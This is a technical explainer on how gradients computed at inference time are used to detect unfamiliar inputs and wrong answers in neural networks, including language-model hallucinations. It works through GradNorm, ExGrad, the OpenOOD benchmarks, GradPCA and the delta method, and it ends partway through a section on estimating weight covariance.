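# What gradients computed at inference time reveal about a model's errors and unfamiliar inputs

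## What a gradient is at inference time and how a detector is scored

A gradient computed at inference time measures how a trained neural network's output would respond to small changes in the network's weights, the numbers set by training. Engineers normally compute gradients only during training, to decide which way to adjust each weight. Inference is the stage when the network is in use, and it can produce an answer then without gradients. Researchers compute them anyway to look for signs of errors and unfamiliar inputs, because a network will answer almost any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the answer often carries no sign that it is wrong. In language models, a fluent answer that is false or unsupported is called a hallucination.

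The idea comes from image recognition. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) used gradients to adjust an image slightly before classifying it. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) proposed using the size of the gradient as a measure of how unfamiliar an image is. By 2026 several groups were applying related methods to language models, and others were using gradients to trace an answer back to the training examples behind it. Researchers disagree about whether gradients reveal anything beyond the numbers a network produces in ordinary use. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) argued that they are largely unnecessary for image classifiers.

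### From input to answer, and back

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and hands the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer puts out are its activations, or hidden states, and the whole run from input to output is the forward pass. In a classifier, the last layer converts the final activation vector h into one raw score per class, zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting activation j to class i. (Most networks also add a constant to each score, left out here.) The softmax function then turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

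pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Raw scores of 1.386 and 0 have exponentials of 4 and 1, so they give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A language model does the same with one class for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and generates its answer one token at a time.

A loss function compares these probabilities with a target t, the answer or distribution that the output should match. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ. If the target is a single class, the loss is the negative logarithm of that class's probability, which is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 1.61 for a probability of 0.2. The backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. During training, an optimiser uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that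 lowers the loss, whereas a detector at inference uses it as a measurement without changing the weights.

For the last layer the gradient has a simple form. Because the target values sum to one, the loss equals log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − Σᵢ tᵢzᵢ, and its derivative with respect to the raw score zᵢ is pᵢ − tᵢ, the output error for that class. The raw score in turn changes with the weight Wᵢⱼ at the rate hⱼ. Multiplying the two rates gives

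∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (pᵢ − tᵢ) hⱼ

Suppose h = (1, 2), the probabilities are p = (0.8, 0.2) and the target is class one, so t = (1, 0). The output error is (−0.2, 0.2). The two weights leading to class one have gradients of −0.2 and −0.4, and the two leading to class two have gradients of 0.2 and 0.4. A negative gradient means that raising the weight would lower the loss. Moving each weight against its gradient by a tenth of the gradient's size raises the probability of class one from 0.80 to about 0.83.

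Detectors often reduce the gradient to a single number, its norm. In this example, the sum of absolute values is 1.2, which equals the summed size of the activations (3) times the summed size of the output error (0.4). *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) derives this kind of product for its own detector. The forward pass already supplies both factors, so a score built on the last layer's gradient can combine activations and output probabilities usefully, but it cannot contain information that those two lack.

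*GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient for a weight matrix inside a language model. It is again an error signal multiplied by a hidden state, now summed over all the tokens in the text. This error signal is harder to interpret because it depends on every layer above the matrix, and computing it takes a backward pass.

The gradients so far have been with respect to the weights, but the same backward pass can also give the gradient with respect to an activation or the input. For the last activation vector it is ∂L/∂hⱼ = Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ)Wᵢⱼ, with weights in place of the activations in the earlier formula. These gradients describe how the loss would change if the input or activation were slightly different and the weights stayed fixed. Liang and colleagues used the input gradient to change the pixels slightly in the direction that raised the top probability, then computed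 their score from the new output, not from a gradient norm. Some methods combine changes to the input with weight gradients. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) adds random noise to the vectors that represent the words of a question, then compares weight gradients with and without the noise.

### Choosing a target when no label exists

In training, the target comes from a labelled example. At inference there is no label, so the method has to use a substitute target.

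One option is to treat the model's own answer as the correct label. Liew and colleagues do this with the response a language model produces by picking the most probable token at each step. Their loss includes only the tokens that name the key entity, such as "Christopher Nolan" in the reply "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan". Wang and colleagues also use the model's own response, and they have a variant for use before any response exists. In that variant, the loss is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are.

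GradNorm, a detector by Huang and colleagues, instead uses a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. Lee and AlRegib had earlier used a label that marks every class as present at once, a combination that did not occur in training. Igoe and colleagues compute a gradient norm for each possible class, then average the norms, weighting each by the probability the model gives that class. The norms have to be taken before averaging because the weighted average of the gradients themselves is always zero.

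With a language model, the gradient can also be computed for a fixed reply. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) computes gradients for "Sure" and for "Unfortunately" as replies to every question, whatever the model would have answered. Using the same replies makes the gradients comparable across questions. But these gradients reflect how likely the model is to begin with an acceptance or a refusal, and experiments have to establish how that relates to the truth of the eventual answer.

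The target determines what the gradient measures. With h = (1, 2) as before, the table gives the last-layer gradient norm for three outputs, from nearly certain to evenly split.

| Target | p = (0.99, 0.01) | p = (0.8, 0.2) | p = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 0.06 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Uniform distribution | 2.94 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Average over the model's own predictions | 0.12 | 1.92 | 3.0 |
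| Fixed reply (always class two) | 5.94 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

A confident output gives a small gradient when the target is the model's own answer and a large one when the target is uniform. Huang and colleagues observed the same reversal in real images. Familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones when the target was uniform, and smaller ones when the target was the predicted class. A statement such as "wrong answers have large gradients" therefore means little unless the target is specified.

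### Unfamiliar, wrong and uncertain

Gradient-based detectors have been used to detect three things: unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and uncertainty. Papers sometimes shift from one to another. An unfamiliar input, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), is of a kind absent from the training data, while a familiar one is called in-distribution. Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more data cannot remove. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading is a little off no matter how many times someone measures. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge. A classifier that has seen a hundred dogs and one cat will be unsure about cats, and more pictures of cats would help.

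The three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can label it with high confidence. The input is unfamiliar and the answer is wrong, but the output shows no uncertainty. The opposite happens with ordinary photographs that contain several objects. They come from the same source as the training data, but more than one label is valid, so the probabilities spread out.

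A model can also answer correctly on an unfamiliar input, as when a classifier trained on photographs correctly labels a drawing of a dog. It can also answer a familiar question wrongly with full confidence. Liew and colleagues call it a stubborn hallucination when a language model gives the same false answer with high probability each time it is asked. They contrast this with a transient hallucination, where the model lacks the knowledge and its answers vary between attempts. Measures of uncertainty can catch transient hallucinations but are less useful for stubborn ones, where the model shows little uncertainty.

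Li and colleagues argue that even epistemic uncertainty differs from unfamiliarity, although both concern what the model has not learned. If a model were trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, uncertainty about its weights would fall to zero, but airplanes would be as unfamiliar as before. In an experiment with three image classes, they found that a detector based on epistemic uncertainty became worse as the training set grew.

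*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation precise by deriving the ideal score for each task. For finding unfamiliar inputs, the ideal score is the ratio of an input's probability under the unfamiliar source to its probability under the familiar one, which does not involve the model's answers. For deciding when a model should decline to answer, it is the expected loss. For epistemic uncertainty, it is regret, the part of the expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. When the team compared fourteen methods on data that many people had labelled, some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. A gradient score's success at spotting strange images is therefore weak evidence that it will spot false statements.

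### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A small invented example illustrates the two usual measures of a detector's quality. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives five photographs and five drawings. A higher score means the detector treats the input as more suspicious.

| Detector score | Input | Classifier's answer |
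|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | photograph | right |
| 0.20 | photograph | wrong |
| 0.30 | photograph | right |
| 0.35 | drawing | right |
| 0.40 | photograph | right |
| 0.60 | drawing | wrong |
| 0.70 | photograph | right |
| 0.80 | drawing | right |
| 0.90 | drawing | wrong |
| 0.95 | drawing | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half. If drawings are the bad cases, the drawing scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one drawing and one photograph, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

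FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. The name is short for false positive rate, with "positive" meaning an accepted input. With only five photographs, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 0.70. Two of the five drawings score below that, so FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few in-distribution inputs with the highest scores. If the photograph at 0.70 had scored 0.50, FPR95 would have halved to 20%, while AUROC would have risen only to 0.92.

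The same scores can also be used to find wrong answers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats finding wrong answers and finding unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks but uses AUROC for both, changing only the definition of a bad case. The example has four wrong answers and six right ones, which make 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC drops to 0.71 although the detector is unchanged.

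A detector with a high AUROC can still misjudge individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The entropy of its predictions separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, but the network labeled some clothing very confidently and was very uncertain about some malformed digits. On harder image collections, Li and colleagues found that common detectors based on a classifier's outputs had an average FPR95 above 60%. When they restricted the familiar images to those with several valid labels, AUROC fell to around 0.6.

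For language models, gradient methods are an alternative to three established ways of catching wrong answers. Semantic entropy, as defined in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), measures how spread out a model's answers to a question are when several are sampled and grouped by meaning. P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), is the probability that a model assigns to its own proposed answer being correct. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether an answer is right. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from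 a different dataset than the test questions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

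## Gradient norms as detectors of unfamiliar images

Early developers of gradient-based detectors agreed that familiar and unfamiliar images should produce gradients of different sizes, but they disagreed about which should be larger, largely because they used different targets to compute them. It is harder to determine whether the gradient's size adds anything to a simpler calculation from the network's ordinary output.

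### The first detectors

ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends a baseline by Hendrycks and Gimpel. The baseline scores an image by its highest class probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and treats a low value as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. ODIN divides the raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. It also adds the small pixel shift described earlier, which tends to raise the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones and so makes the two groups easier to separate.

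On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Huang and colleagues found that the pixel shift brought no further improvement, so they set it to zero. The ODIN results in that comparison therefore use no gradients.

In 2020 Lee and AlRegib took gradients with respect to the weights instead of the input. In training, a larger gradient moves the weights further. They reasoned that a trained network should need only small weight changes to fit an image like those it was trained on, and larger changes to fit an unfamiliar one.

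They use a target label that marks every class as present because no such label occurs in training. A network trained to recognise dogs and horses would therefore need some change to its weights to fit this label, even for a photograph of a dog. But the network already has features that describe dogs (a feature is a visual pattern that part of the network responds to), so training would only have to connect those features to the new label. For an unfamiliar image, training would also have to produce new features, so the gradient should be larger.

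The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and converts the class's raw score zᵢ into a probability, σ(zᵢ) = 1/(1 + exp(−zᵢ)). When the target answer is yes for every class, the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ is (σ(zᵢ) − 1)/C, where C is the number of classes. Classes with low raw scores therefore contribute most to the gradient. Lee and AlRegib computed the sum of squared gradient entries for each set of weights in the network, then trained a small second network to classify images as familiar or unfamiliar from these sums.

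In a preliminary test, a network trained on handwritten digits had much smaller gradients on new digits than on house numbers or natural photographs, while the loss values for these collections overlapped. One network in the main tests was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the gradient detector reached an AUROC of 0.998. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each class, reached 0.971. The Mahalanobis detector did better on TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, where it reached 0.997 and the gradient detector 0.932.

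Lee and AlRegib got these results by training their detector on examples from the same collection of unfamiliar images that they used for testing. This made the task easier than it is in practice, where nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like. When Huang and colleagues repeated the method on ImageNet with random noise in place of the unfamiliar training images, its average FPR95 was 70.15%, compared with 54.70% for their own detector, which needs no unfamiliar examples.

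*Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) extended the approach to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The gradient detector's AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 across six kinds of attack and two network designs. It outperformed the Mahalanobis detector on four of the attacks, in one case by 0.96 to 0.76, but did worse on the two simplest.

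The team also compared the sizes of gradients and activations layer by layer. Adversarial images had clearly larger gradients than ordinary images, but their activations were about the same size. This is some evidence that gradients are more useful for detection, but activations have other properties besides size. The Mahalanobis detector also uses activations, and it separated the adversarial images almost perfectly in the two attacks where it won. Lee and colleagues attributed the weaker results on TinyImageNet to its resemblance to CIFAR-10 in the types and scales of objects, since the gap between two collections' gradients shrinks as their images become more similar.

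### How GradNorm works

Huang and colleagues expected familiar images to have the larger gradients. The loss in their detector, GradNorm, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the network's output p to the uniform distribution u:

D(u‖p) = Σᵢ (1/C) log((1/C)/pᵢ) = −(1/C) Σᵢ log pᵢ − log C

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The rest is the cross-entropy loss with a uniform target, which equals the average of the C losses from treating each class in turn as the correct label.

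With a target of 1/C for every class, the earlier formula for the last layer's gradient becomes

∂D/∂Wᵢⱼ = (pᵢ − 1/C) hⱼ

GradNorm is the sum of the absolute values of these entries, which again splits into a product:

Σᵢⱼ |pᵢ − 1/C| |hⱼ| = (Σⱼ |hⱼ|) × (Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/C|) = U × V

U is the total size of the final activations. V is the distance of the output from uniform. It is zero when all classes are equally probable and approaches 2(1 − 1/C) when one class has nearly all the probability.

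Suppose a classifier with three classes receives two images. The first produces strong activations (U = 10) and a confident output, p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The second produces weaker activations (U = 6) and a less confident output, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). V is 0.567 + 0.283 + 0.283 = 1.133 for the first image and 0.167 + 0.033 + 0.133 = 0.333 for the second. If the target is the predicted class instead, the output error is 2(1 − p), where p is that class's probability. This gives 0.2 for the first image and 1.0 for the second.

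| Image | U | V | Gradient norm, uniform target | Gradient norm, predicted class as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10 | 1.133 | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| Hesitant | 6 | 0.333 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

As in the earlier example, the choice of target determines which image scores higher, but here it also changes the effect of U. With the uniform target, both factors are larger for the confident image, so multiplying by U increases the ratio between the two scores from 3.4 to 5.7. With the predicted class as the target, the output error is five times larger for the hesitant image, but that image's weaker activations reduce the ratio between the scores to three. If familiar images usually have both stronger activations and more confident outputs, the uniform target should separate them from unfamiliar images better than the predicted class does.

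Huang and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet. With the predicted class as the target, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs, switching to the uniform target reduced FPR95 by 48 percentage points, to 46.48%. The predicted-class score must therefore have had an FPR95 of about 95%, the same as a random score.

The result does not contradict Lee and AlRegib's finding that unfamiliar images have larger gradients. The two methods use different losses, although Igoe and colleagues describe them as using the same loss with opposite explanations. With a target that marks every class as correct, the loss is low only when all the raw scores are high, whereas with a uniform target they only need to be equal. Lee and AlRegib also used gradients from every layer, where the simple product does not apply.

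### Results and ablations

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a network trained on ImageNet, using four collections of unfamiliar photographs: one of plants and animals, two of scenes and one of textures. GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.70%. The best competing method, the energy score, had 71.03%, followed by ODIN with 72.99% and MSP with 76.96%. The energy score is log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), which is high when the network gives at least one class a high raw score. The difference in AUROC was smaller: GradNorm had 0.863 and the energy score had 0.827.

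On a second network design, DenseNet, GradNorm reduced the average FPR95 from 51.29% to 41.00% but raised AUROC only from 0.873 to 0.881. GradNorm also had the best averages when the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. But with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the energy score was better at detecting scenes, with an FPR95 of 46.48% against GradNorm's 57.85%.

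Huang and colleagues then varied one part of the method at a time. The factors U and V performed much worse separately than together, with an average FPR95 of 71.00% for U alone and 73.18% for V alone. Combining them helps because activation size and output confidence fail on partly different images.

Changing the temperature shows the same thing. A very low temperature pushes nearly all the probability onto one class for every image, so V becomes almost constant and only U still varies. At a temperature of 0.0625, average FPR95 was 70.95%, almost the same as for U alone. A very high temperature makes all outputs nearly uniform, and this also hurt performance. The standard temperature of 1 gave the best average, although 2 was better for both scene collections.

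The choice of layer had a large effect. Gradients from the last layer gave the 54.70% result, while gradients from all layers together gave 69.35%. When Huang and colleagues used each of the network's four main blocks of layers separately, the block nearest the output did best, at 65.07%, and the other three gave between 71% and 75%. This fits poorly with the idea that a gradient detects missing features, since a network builds most of its features in its earlier layers. But adding up all the entries is a crude way to combine layers, because layers with many weights or large gradients can dominate the total and hide a useful signal in the others.

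How the gradient's size was measured mattered just as much. Summing absolute values worked far better than taking the square root of the summed squares, which raised average FPR95 to 76.83%, or using only the largest entry, which raised it to 83.56%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sum of absolute values works best because, unlike the other measures, it gives no extra weight to the largest entries. But the best measure varied with the images. For textures, one that gives even less weight to large entries reduced FPR95 from 61.42% to 33.40%.

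GradNorm also became less effective on larger networks. Its FPR95 was 55.84% on a 101-layer network of standard width and 66.20% on a network of the same depth but three times the width. Huang and colleagues suggest that excess capacity makes the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images more alike. They did not report how other detectors performed on the same networks, so the decline may not be specific to gradients.

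### The argument that the gradient is unnecessary

GradNorm equals U × V, so it can be computed without a backward pass. Igoe and colleagues based their 2022 reply on this. Huang and colleagues had presented the product as an explanation of why gradients are informative, but Igoe and colleagues took it as evidence that the gradient added nothing beyond U and V, and they looked for better ways to combine the two.

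To find out whether the uniform target was essential, they first built ExGrad, the probability-weighted average of gradient norms mentioned earlier. For the last layer, the norm for label k is 2U(1 − pₖ), because the output error is 1 − pₖ for the label itself and adds up to the same amount over all the other classes. Averaging over the labels gives

ExGrad = 2U Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Each term pₖ(1 − pₖ) is the variance of a yes-or-no variable for whether the image belongs to class k. The sum is small for a confident output and large for an uncertain one. In the earlier example, ExGrad is 3.7 for the image with the confident output and 7.4 for the other image.

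Igoe and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. The small-scale set used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. A network trained on one of them had to detect images from each of the others, which made six pairs. The large-scale set used ImageNet and the same four collections of unfamiliar images as Huang and colleagues. The table gives average AUROCs, with gradient scores computed on the last layer.

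| Score | Ingredients | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | activations and output | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad | activations and output | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Distance from uniform (V) | output only | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| One minus the summed class variances | output only | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| MSP | output only | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Energy | output only | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| U × energy | activations and output | 0.896 | 0.879 |

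On the small collections, the best scores came from V, the part of GradNorm computed from the network's output alone. Dropping U and keeping only V raised the average AUROC from 0.906 to 0.935. The results varied widely between dataset pairs, so the averages alone are weak evidence, but V beat GradNorm on five of the six pairs. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network tested on images of house numbers, where GradNorm reached 0.995 and V reached 0.948.

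On ImageNet, by contrast, multiplying by U improved the energy score, MSP and V on all four unfamiliar collections. Igoe and colleagues relate this to the overconfidence of large networks, which makes their output probabilities a less reliable sign of familiarity. The product of U and energy also beat GradNorm on all four collections. ExGrad, which had done well on the small collections, performed poorly. One likely reason is that its two factors work against each other, since familiar images tend to have larger activations, which raise ExGrad, and more confident outputs, which lower it. But this cannot be the whole explanation. When Igoe and colleagues reversed the variance term so that it agreed with U, multiplying by U still reduced its AUROC on ImageNet from 0.799 to 0.748, and they were unsure why.

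They also tried twelve measures of activation size, each combined with four output scores. The best of the 48 combinations reached 0.917 on ImageNet, but they acknowledge that they chose it by its performance on the test images, so the figure probably overstates performance on new data. The 0.879 result for U × energy did not depend on this search.

Igoe and colleagues also question Lee and AlRegib's explanation that a large gradient shows the network needs new features, which they call the feature-extraction hypothesis. They point out that the usual gradient scores involve only one image. A network can fit a single image to a label by changing its output for that image, without learning anything general about images, even if this makes its outputs for other images worse.

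They therefore designed a score called BatchGrad, whose loss penalizes such a shortcut. The loss combines the test image with one training image from each class, along with their correct labels. Lowering it requires fitting the new image while still classifying the familiar ones correctly. If gradients reflect a need for new features, the gradient over all layers should then be more informative than the gradient of the last layer, which only combines existing features. But the last layer alone did better, with an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.787 for all layers.

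This test is less conclusive than its averages suggest. The whole difference comes from the two pairs with the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer score was no better than guessing (0.505 and 0.502) and the last-layer score reached about 0.92. Over the other four pairs, the averages were practically equal, at 0.929 for all layers and 0.928 for the last. Something specific to the CIFAR-10 network may have caused the failure. For example, the gradients of the ten training images may have been so large in its earlier layers that they obscured the gradient of the test image. The experiment does not support the feature-extraction hypothesis, but it does not refute it either, because the two scores differed substantially on only one network.

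The argument against last-layer gradient norms is much stronger because it is algebraic. No such norm can outperform the best score built from the final activations and the output probabilities. In the experiments, GradNorm was not even the best simple combination of the two.

The algebra and the experiments leave the question open for earlier layers. The gradient norm there does not reduce to U and an output score, but simple norms over all layers have so far shown little benefit. ExGrad averaged 0.926 on the small collections with all layers and 0.925 with the last, and GradNorm got slightly worse when all layers were used. A norm also discards the gradient's direction, so two images can have gradients of the same size that would change the network in completely different ways. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but conclude that the existing methods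 had used only information available by easier means.

### GradNorm on standard benchmarks

Developers of detectors choose their own networks and image collections, so their results are hard to compare. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods under common conditions. They divided the unfamiliar images into near ones, which are hard to tell from the familiar images, and far ones, which are easier. For a CIFAR-10 network, near images include photographs of other objects, and far images include digits and textures. The table compares the AUROC of GradNorm with that of MSP, the simplest baseline. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

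| Familiar images | GradNorm, near | MSP, near | GradNorm, far | MSP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.549 | 0.880 | 0.576 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.803 | 0.691 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.728 | 0.833 | 0.843 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.852 |

GradNorm beat MSP only on far images with the full ImageNet. Among the 19 methods in that comparison that work on an already trained network, it came sixth on far images and thirteenth on near ones. ASH, which simplifies the activations of a late layer and uses no gradients, led with scores of 0.957 on far images and 0.782 on near ones. On near images with CIFAR-10, GradNorm came nineteenth out of 20 and was only a little better than guessing.

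The CIFAR-10 result is far below the average AUROC of 0.931 that Huang and colleagues reported for GradNorm. They used ResNet-20, a small network designed for such images, while Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18, which is much wider despite its lower number. The gap would fit the decline with width that Huang and colleagues observed on ImageNet, although none of these studies varied the width of a CIFAR-10 network to check. The choice of unfamiliar images can hardly explain the gap, since both groups used house numbers, scenes and textures. A good result for GradNorm on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

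GradNorm did better in a harder version of the test, which Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection. It adds altered images of familiar objects, such as blurred photographs and drawings, which a good detector should accept but most tend to reject. On near images with ImageNet, MSP's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608, while GradNorm's fell from 0.730 to 0.627. On far images, GradNorm reached 0.835 and MSP 0.723. GradNorm therefore seems less sensitive than MSP to changes in style or image quality, but an AUROC of 0.627 is still poor.

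GradNorm has not done better in more recent comparisons. *RankOOD* (2025) lists it at 82.67% on near images and 66.45% on far ones, against 54.82% and 35.43% for MSP. These figures appear to be FPR95, so lower is better. The baseline results seem to come from OpenOOD, so they are not independent evidence, but they do show that GradNorm is now a weak baseline for new methods.

### Direction and attribution

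Later detectors use properties of the gradient other than its size. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses its direction. During training, the gradients of images from the same class tend to become similar, so the gradients of familiar images lie close to a small number of shared directions. GradPCA computes the average gradient for each class and finds the main directions along which these averages differ. It scores a new image by the fraction of its gradient's length that lies along those directions, and a low score suggests that the image is unfamiliar. If the only such direction is the first of two axes, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and extends 3 units along that axis, so its score is 0.6. A gradient of (30, 40) is ten times longer but has the same score.

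Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients suit this approach better than activations because they have far more dimensions, so an unfamiliar image is less likely to match the familiar directions by accident. GradPCA had the best average AUROC over their six main test settings. But their comparison on CIFAR-100, with a network first trained on a larger collection, weakens the case for gradients, because GradPCA reached an average AUROC of 0.940 while kernel PCA, a similar method that works on activations, reached 0.954.

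The same comparison includes two gradient detectors from 2023. GradOrth also projects gradients onto directions that matter for familiar images, and it reached 0.929. GAIA looks for abnormal patterns, such as an unusual number of zeros, in attributions, which are gradients that indicate how much each internal feature contributes to the output. Its two versions scored 0.813 and 0.640, both below MSP's 0.821. GAIA's performance depends heavily on how the network was trained. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the version that scored 0.640 overall had an AUROC of 0.818 on the pretrained network and 0.973 on a network trained only on CIFAR-100. Seleznova and colleagues found a similar pattern more generally. Methods that compare an image with the typical features of familiar ones did best on pretrained networks, while methods that look for abnormal behaviour did better on networks trained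 from scratch.

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses gradients to choose which of the network's final activations to remove. It computes how strongly the raw score of the predicted class depends on each activation, sets the most influential 5% to zero, estimates the new raw scores and computes their energy. Gu and colleagues reason that high confidence on an unfamiliar image often depends on a few accidental matches, while confidence on a familiar image has broader support. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, average FPR95 was 7.91%, compared to 13.92% for the best competing method, and with CIFAR-100 it was 23.15%, compared to 28.27%. The ImageNet results are harder to trust because the paper gives identical figures for MSP, ODIN, energy and another baseline on two different networks, so at least one set must be wrong. The gradient also plays a smaller role than the name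 implies. When the last layer is linear, the gradient of a class's raw score with respect to the final activations is the list of weights leading to that class. The method then removes the activations with the largest weights for the predicted class, which requires no backward pass.

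## The gradient as a measure of how uncertain the weights are

Most of the detectors in the previous section used gradients because gradients seemed to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but there is also a statistical reason to use them. Many other settings of a network's weights would usually have fit the training data about as well. If those settings would produce different answers to a question, the network's answer deserves less trust. The gradient measures how much an answer would change if the weights changed. Combining it with an estimate of how uncertain the weights are gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

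### The delta method

Let w* be the trained weights and p(w) the probability that a network with weights w gives to some answer. For weights close to w*, a straight-line approximation gives

p(w) ≈ p(w*) + gᵀ(w − w*)

Here g is the gradient of the probability with respect to the weights, and gᵀ(w − w*) multiplies each entry of g by the change in the corresponding weight and adds up the results. Now treat w as random, drawn from the settings that fit the training data. Its covariance matrix S has the variance of each weight on the diagonal, and its other entries Sᵢⱼ describe how weights i and j vary together. Since p(w*) is a constant, the variance of the prediction is

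Var[p] ≈ gᵀSg = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ Sᵢⱼ gⱼ

Statisticians call this the delta method. It uses the gradient of a probability, whereas most of the earlier detectors used the gradient of a loss. If the loss is −log p, the gradient of p is −p times the gradient of the loss.

The off-diagonal entries of S can matter more than the diagonal ones. Suppose a model with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the features x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The training data then determine the sum of the weights but not the individual weights, so if w₁ is too high, w₂ is too low by about the same amount. A covariance matrix with 0.505 on the diagonal and −0.495 elsewhere describes this.

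For this model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. For a familiar input such as (1, 1), the output's variance is 0.505 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.495 = 0.02, because the errors in the two weights nearly cancel. The input (1, 0) breaks the pattern in the training data, and the variance there is 0.505, about 25 times as large. But its gradient has a squared length of 1 instead of 2, so a detector that used only the gradient's size would rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

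### Estimating the covariance

The gradient is easy to compute, but the covariance is not. The usual starting point is the Laplace approximation, which treats weight settings with a lower training loss as more plausible. The plausibility of a setting is proportional to exp(−L), where L is the loss summed over the training data, plus any penalty on large weights. Near a minimum, L rises approximately as ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This makes the distribution of plausible weights a bell curve with covariance H⁻¹. If the curvature along some direction is 100, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 along it. If the curvature is 1, the standard deviation is 1. Training data therefore leave the most uncertainty where the loss is flattest. (The largest eigenvalue of H, by contrast, is a common measure of sharpness, which the next section covers.)

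The Fisher information matrix is a common substitute for the Hessian. It averages the products gᵢgⱼ over inputs and possible outputs, where g is now the gradient of the output's log-probability. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) explains that the Fisher matrix is convenient because it approximates the Hessian well in a trained network, requires only first derivatives, and never has negative eigenvalues. The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues if training stopped before reaching a minimum, and then its inverse is not a valid covariance.

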